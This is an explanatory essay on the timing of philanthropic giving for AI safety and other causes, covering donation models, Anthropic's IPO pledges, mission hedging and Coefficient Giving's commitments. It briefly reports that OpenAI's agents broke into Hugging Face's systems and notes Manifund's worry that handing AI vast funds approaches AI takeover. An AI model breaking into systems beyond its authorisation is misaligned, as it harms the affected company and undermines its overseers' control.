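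How much the timing of a gift matters depends on how quickly extra spending loses value. Suppose the value of a year's philanthropy is the logarithm of total spending, and a donor can give $1 billion now or $10 billion later. Giving now raises the total from $1 billion to $2 billion and adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Giving later raises it from $990 billion to $1,000 billion and adds ln(1,000/990) ≈ 0.01005. Waiting is better only if the later year counts more than about 69 times as much as this one, or 138 times if the money has a 50% chance of being lost before then.

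The answer changes a lot under other assumptions. In every row below, the donor gives either $1 billion now or $10 billion later, and the money is safe.

| Later total, including the donor's $10 billion | Value of total spending | How much the later year must count, relative to this year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | Logarithm | 69 times |
| $100 billion | Logarithm | 6.6 times |
| $20 billion | Logarithm | Equally |
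| $1,000 billion | Square root | 2.6 times |
| $1,000 billion | Proportional | A tenth |

If everyone who gives today had their money grow tenfold and nobody else started giving, the total would be $20 billion and the donor would lose nothing by waiting. The factor of 69 therefore comes entirely from new donors, and it depends on them funding the same work. A donor with unusual aims, such as research on population ethics, would face far less crowding than one who wants to fund mainstream AI safety.

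Under the logarithmic model, cheap AI labour doesn't change the value of a donation. If every dollar buys 100 times as much research, total research rises 100-fold with or without the donor's money, so the difference between the two logarithms stays the same. MacAskill and Davidson's argument about hiring therefore cannot justify the factor of 69. That factor would have to come from higher stakes in the later year, or from decisions made then being easier to influence.

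MacAskill thinks a great deal will be at stake. According to Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's essay on a public forum, MacAskill believes the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. It may also be easier to see how to reach them once the intelligence explosion has begun. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter on Carol N's post quoted, argues that by then either people will be dead or will have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. In either case, he thinks the moments of highest leverage will have passed. He adds that buying AI shares may speed up the problem the donor wants to solve.

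Manifund also argues that a donor who waits until AI can run a foundation, and then gives the AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, is close to letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still have influence, for example on American elections, where it expected $20 billion of spending in 2026.

The two sides are closer on what to fund now. MacAskill thinks today's opportunities could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best use of money now is often to prepare for giving more, and faster, later. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already provide this preparation, because new organisations need years to find useful work and earn trust, and donors need practice. A commenter on Carol N's post suggested physical work, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter and building pilot factories, and wanted it finished well before AGI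 because the risk of nuclear war and pandemics could rise as AGI approaches.

A reader of Manifund's essay questioned *R* instead. The reader wrote that if anyone could reliably earn such returns, people would be starting trading firms to do it. The reader owned AI shares but objected to treating their future gains as known. Manifund replied that AI investments have done very well, but giving will grow faster still.

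### How fast to spend when nobody knows the date

Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, worked out a schedule for his own giving. Most of what he expects to give in his lifetime is in a donor-advised fund, a US charitable account that lets donors take the tax deduction immediately and choose the recipients later. He assumes that money is worthless after the singularity, his term for the point at which AI transforms everything. In the test, *m* is then zero, so no return can justify saving past that date. Before the singularity, the effects of earlier gifts have more time to compound, while later gifts benefit from better information. He isn't sure which matters more, so he would give equal amounts each year if he knew the date.

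Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. Dickens would split the fund in half and give one half away at 20% a year and the other at 10%. As a share of the whole fund, he would give 15% a year for five years, then 5% a year for five more if the singularity had not arrived. With many possible dates, the donation in year *t* is

*d*(*t*) = Σ *p*(*T*)/*T*, summed over every date *T* from *t* onwards,

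where *p*(*T*) is the probability that the singularity comes in year *T*. For a median of seven years, Dickens tried two probability distributions, one of which gives more weight to very late dates. Both recommended giving about 20% at first and less each year after that. He advises recalculating before every donation.

The commenter OscarD objected that the model left out investment returns. He thought returns of 50–100% a year were reasonable, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. He reasoned that if AI and its supply chain grow from perhaps 3% of the world's capital to nearly all of it over a decade, their owners will gain about 30-fold. Dickens assumes returns of 5% after inflation, which would barely change his results. He replied that a fund's recent success is no reason to expect it to continue, because other investors can see the same record and will already have bid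 up the price.

OscarD's 30-fold gain is about 40% a year, and even that assumes today's shareholders keep their portion of the industry. If AI companies grow by selling new shares, much of the gain will go to the people who buy them.

Investment returns may also matter less to the giving schedule than OscarD or Dickens supposed. If the value of each year's giving is logarithmic in the amount given that year, a higher return makes later gifts larger but reduces the value of each dollar in them by the same proportion. With either OscarD's or Dickens's returns, the best plan for the five-or-ten-year example is to set aside about 13% of the starting fund for each of the first five years and 7% for each of the other five. High returns favour waiting only if the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly, as yearly giving grows, than it does in the logarithmic case.

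Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much more detailed model in 2022. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides each year's spending between safety research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns 20% interest a year at first and eventually 8.5%. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. The probability that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research and influence raise it a little at first, then a lot, then a little again.

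They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year during the 2020s, when actual spending was at most 3%. The highest rate applied if AGI was likely by about 2030 and safety was hard. If safety was hard but AGI was further off, funders did better by saving until they could afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

Trammell thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget, but he found errors large enough to make the numbers unreliable. A donor who controls only part of the budget also has to consider how others will respond, as in Manifund's example.

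Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the money available included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks. Their shortest timeline, with a median of 2030, is no longer especially short. Their main results also assumed no spending after a clear warning that AGI was close, which is when MacAskill and Cotra expect money to be most useful. When Cook and Corlouer let a funder spend 10% of its money in the six months after such a warning, their measure of success rose by 36%, and the best rate of spending before the warning rose too.

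In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) considered a different milestone, AI surpassing 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

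Dickens's method shows how much the difference between the two forecasts could affect a donor's giving, though neither forecast gives a date at which money stops mattering. A donor certain that the date is 2050 would give about 4% a year. A donor who thought the end of 2027 and 2050 equally likely would give 52% in the coming year and 2% a year after that. Even a donor who put only a 20% chance on the earlier date would give 23% in the coming year.

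Short timelines also limit *R*. At 100% a year, a fund takes more than three years to grow tenfold, so an explosion in 2027 would bring MacAskill and Davidson's returns only if AI shares jumped when it began. An explosion that early would also narrow their disagreement with Manifund over dates, because a donor who waited for it could still spend most of the money by the end of 2029. If AGI comes around 2050, a donor who waited would have to hold the money for more than twenty years, leaving far more time for values to drift, while organisations funded today would have decades to grow.

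## What donors are doing with their money

Much of the new money that Manifund expects will come from the owners and staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each for its stock market listing. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day but had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

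The company, its employees and its founders have all promised shares to charity, so the value of their promises changes with the share price. At $87.64, the promises were worth roughly this much:

| Who made the promise | What they promised | Value | When the shares can start to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5% of the company, held in its Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
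| Employees, with a company match | Pledged shares, matched 3-for-1 for longer-serving staff and 1-for-1 for newer staff | $70 billion | Mostly spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders | 80% of their own shares | $118 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The dates for employees and founders depend on lock-ups, which stop insiders from selling for a set time after a listing. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for employees and up to 365 for founders, though either could end a little sooner depending on when the company reports its quarterly results. The founders' promise is also the least certain, because Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

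Charities may have to wait even after the lock-ups end. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year. Anthropic has already committed about $400 million separately, or about 0.15% of the total in the table: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area.

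### How much will go to AI safety

Most of the money may go to other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI. Safety research will stay inside the company. Anthropic also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so campaigners for AI regulation can't expect money from those shares.

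Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure, at least $37 billion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Both figures include donations to all causes. One Anthropic co-founder, for instance, is about to give to a US government savings programme for children.

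AI safety is a much smaller field. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, March 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct its grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year and should soon pass $1 billion. Suppose the field spends $500 million a year now and later also receives 5% of Berger's $40 billion. Its spending would rise fivefold, to $2.5 billion. With logarithmic returns, a dollar given then would do a fifth as much good as a dollar given now. A donor who expects to multiply their money more than fivefold by then could still do better by waiting. The value of a dollar falls far less here than in Manifund's example, where total giving rose 500-fold.

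The new money might also arrive slowly. If $1 billion arrived each year, each of Hazell's grantmakers would have to distribute between $17 million and $33 million of it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, said few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

### The argument for selling AI shares early

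In 2025, while Anthropic was still private, some AI safety advocates urged people who owned shares in leading AI companies to sell most of the shares they meant to donate and give the money away immediately. They expected donations to be plentiful later, and they argued that early grants grow in value much as shares do. If an organisation doubles in size every year, a grant that lets it start a year earlier makes it twice as big at every later date, until it runs out of good people to hire or useful things to do.

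They thought policy work was the most neglected. AI safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence US policy, while figures in the AI industry had just announced plans to spend over $100 million against regulation. Campaigners need years to build relationships with officials, and small early laws can make larger ones easier to pass, as the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957 did for the much stronger Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Waiting would not help donors outspend their opponents, because many opponents own AI shares too. And once voters care strongly about AI, politicians will pay more attention to them and less to donations.

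The $10 million figure is now out of date. Anthropic alone has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Policy work could still be underfunded compared with what its opponents spend, but donors should check current spending before relying on the 2025 estimate.

Selling early has also turned out to be expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, about an eighth of its value at the listing. Even after dilution from new shares, anyone who sold at that valuation gave up several times what they received. To justify the sale, a gift in 2025 would have to do several times as much good per dollar as a gift in 2027. AI safety spending doesn't seem to have grown enough for crowding alone to account for that difference, so much of it would have to come from the growth of the organisations funded in 2025. The shares may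 not do as well again.

Another objection is that donors will know more in a year. One person who raised it had put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, which can give only to tax-deductible charities, and later concluded that the best opportunities were elsewhere. Another reader used a numerical example to show the value of flexibility. Suppose a donor thinks $1 for a favourite project now is worth $1.70 for the same project next year. They might find something better by then, so $1.40 that they can spend on anything next year is worth as much as the $1.70. They should then wait if they expect their money to grow by more than 40%, rather than 70%.

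Advocates of early giving replied that the donor with the fund might have discovered political giving sooner by trying to choose a recipient instead of putting it off. They also argued that donors learn largely from what funded projects find out, so if everyone waits, everyone learns less. And because next year's donor will always know more than this year's, the argument for waiting could justify delay until it is too late to start anything. They suggested that an unsure donor could instead list the questions that might change their mind and fund work on those. This last suggestion seems the most useful, because the money could reduce the donor's uncertainty.

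Others doubted that later money would be so plentiful. One reader argued that the biggest funders could already spend ten times as much, but that caution and slow grantmaking were holding them back. Another had expected many new donors after the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but they never came. If there are too few people to judge projects, donors who can judge them themselves have an advantage now, whatever happens to the price of AI shares.

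### Holding AI shares as a hedge

Mission hedging gives some donors a reason to keep AI shares even if they don't expect the shares to beat the market. It means holding investments that pay most when the problem a donor cares about is worst. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed it in a 2017 paper about foundations that own shares in companies they object to. For example, a foundation that fights climate change might hold oil shares because it will need more money if the oil industry booms. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their resources, later applied the idea to AI.

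Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a donor has $1 million to invest. AI shares would turn it into $2.5 million if progress is fast and $0.5 million if it is slow. A broad index fund would turn it into $1.5 million either way, so the average return is the same. Now suppose each $1 million spent later does 3 units of good if progress is fast, because the danger is greater, and 1 unit if it is slow:

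- AI shares: ½ × 2.5 × 3 + ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 4 units
- Index fund: ½ × 1.5 × 3 + ½ × 1.5 × 1 = 3 units

The AI shares do a third more good because they deliver the money when it is most useful.

Advocates of selling drew the opposite conclusion from the same link between AI shares and AI progress. If the shares rise sharply, AGI is probably close, and donors will wish they had spent their money sooner. In the example, $1 million might do only 1 unit of good if progress is fast, because there is no time left to use it well, and 3 units if progress is slow. Investing in AI shares would then do 2 units of good on average, while investing in the index fund would still do 3.

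Which of them is right depends on how quickly the donor can turn money into useful work. A donor who plans to rent chips or buy AI labour could spend a sudden gain within months, so the hedge makes sense. Training researchers or winning the trust of officials takes years, so a donor who wants to do that should pay for it before the shares soar. What other donors own also matters. If most funders of AI safety already hold AI shares, the field will have plenty of money if progress is fast and little if it is slow, so one more donor could help more by holding something else.

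Anthropic's fund is an unusually strong hedge, whether or not the company intends it as one. The board may add 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, which is reportedly the listing price. It could make the first addition at a share price of about $124.50, which is 42% above the price on 23 November. If it did, the fund would be worth twice as much as it was on that date. If AI's success puts many people out of work, the fund would have the most money when they needed it.

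### What a crash would do

The hedge fails if AI shares fall while AI itself remains dangerous. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, raised the risk of a crash at an AI safety strategy meeting in October. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), published for the Effective Altruism Forum's Funding Strategy Week in November, he asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied with an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own guess would be higher, if anything.

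An 80% fall would cut the $144 billion that Anthropic and its employees have promised to about $29 billion. Chen suspects that the other main funders of AI safety are also heavily exposed, including the OpenAI Foundation and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

The damage would depend on the cause. If shares crashed because AI progress had stalled, AGI would probably be further away and donors would have longer to rebuild their funds. One person who answered Chen suggested that money would be worth much less in such a world anyway. But Anthropic could collapse because a rival overtook it or because, as Chen speculates, the government shut it down in favour of another company's AI. AI progress could then continue at full speed while many safety organisations lost their income.

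The advocates of selling suggested swapping private shares for those of public companies such as Nvidia and Google, partly because spreading money across several AI companies protects against any one of them failing. One reader calculated that a mix of Google, Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC, half of it bought with borrowed money, would have earned about 64% a year since 2021. But an investor who borrows half the money loses their entire stake if the shares fall by half, and chip makers would be unlikely to avoid losses in an industry-wide crash.

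The collapse of FTX gave charities some experience of this danger. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Spreading their risk this way would be harder if all their funders owned AI shares.

### Coefficient Giving speeds up

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. It works mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For 2026, it first allocated $175 million to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to improve health in poor countries. It thought this amount would make GiveWell's standard for funding a grant roughly equal to its own. In July it raised the allocation to $1 billion.

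On 30 November it committed a further $3.5 billion, made up of $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria programmes across 2027 and 2028. Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) attributes this mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's long-standing wish to spend faster. It gives two reasons for doing so: Good Ventures and other donors will probably give much more in the coming years, which will use up the cheapest ways of saving lives, and charities need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums.

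Neither reason depends on when AGI arrives. AI is relevant indirectly, because Reid refers readers to Ransohoff's forecast of giving by people who have grown rich from AI. Growth in Good Ventures' own assets may also have played a part, since Good Ventures is one of the funders Reid expects to give more, but the announcement doesn't cite this growth as a reason.

The argument about future donors holds even if money never loses its value. Suppose a health programme will receive $1 billion this year and $3 billion next year, and the value of each year's spending is the natural logarithm of the amount in billions of dollars. The total value is ln 1 + ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If a funder moves $1 billion from next year to this year, so that each year gets $2 billion, the total rises to 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.39.

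Spending faster takes work, even on well-tested programmes. By 30 November, Coefficient Giving had funded $373.4 million of GiveWell's recommendations for the year, less than two-fifths of the $1 billion it had committed. One $62.6 million grant will protect over 27 million people in Nigeria with malaria nets, at about $2.30 per person. Other charities are also preparing for larger sums. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has raised investment for a supply chain that can provide many more handsets.

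Coefficient Giving does connect urgency with AI progress in its AI safety work. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious safety projects, opens with the warning that "the world is not ready for transformative AI". The foundation also funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Stan points out that as AI fortunes pay for more of this work, independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices.

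### Giving and saving by individuals

Most donors have far less money than these funders, and even MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for them. For Anthropic's employees, the company's match may matter more than timing. If someone with a 3-for-1 match gives one share to a charity, the charity receives the value of four. If the match covers only gifts to charities, a lobbying group would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice, leaving tax aside. Donors whose money is already in a donor-advised fund may be able to arrange a swap, giving to a charity someone else favours while that person gives the same amount to a political group.

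People who live on their wages have another reason to save, because they could lose those wages to labour-replacing AI. Suppose a household would lose its income if AI progress is fast, and would then need $200,000 to get through several years without work. If investments perform as in the hedging example, it could cover this by putting either $133,000 into an index fund or $80,000 into AI shares now. The AI shares would leave $53,000 more to give away today. If progress is slow, they would be worth only $40,000, but the household would still have its wages.

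Once the household has saved enough to cover its needs, further savings add much less to its security, which fits L Rudolf L's advice against spending these years piling up personal capital. How much it needs also depends on whether its government would pay a basic income and how soon.

AI shares are poor insurance against a general slump. One person who answered Chen said that some Anthropic employees think a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. A household with most of its savings in AI shares could then lose those savings and its wages at the same time, so it would be safer with some of the money in cash or government bonds. People who work for AI companies are the most exposed, because their salaries, savings and planned donations may all depend on the same share price.
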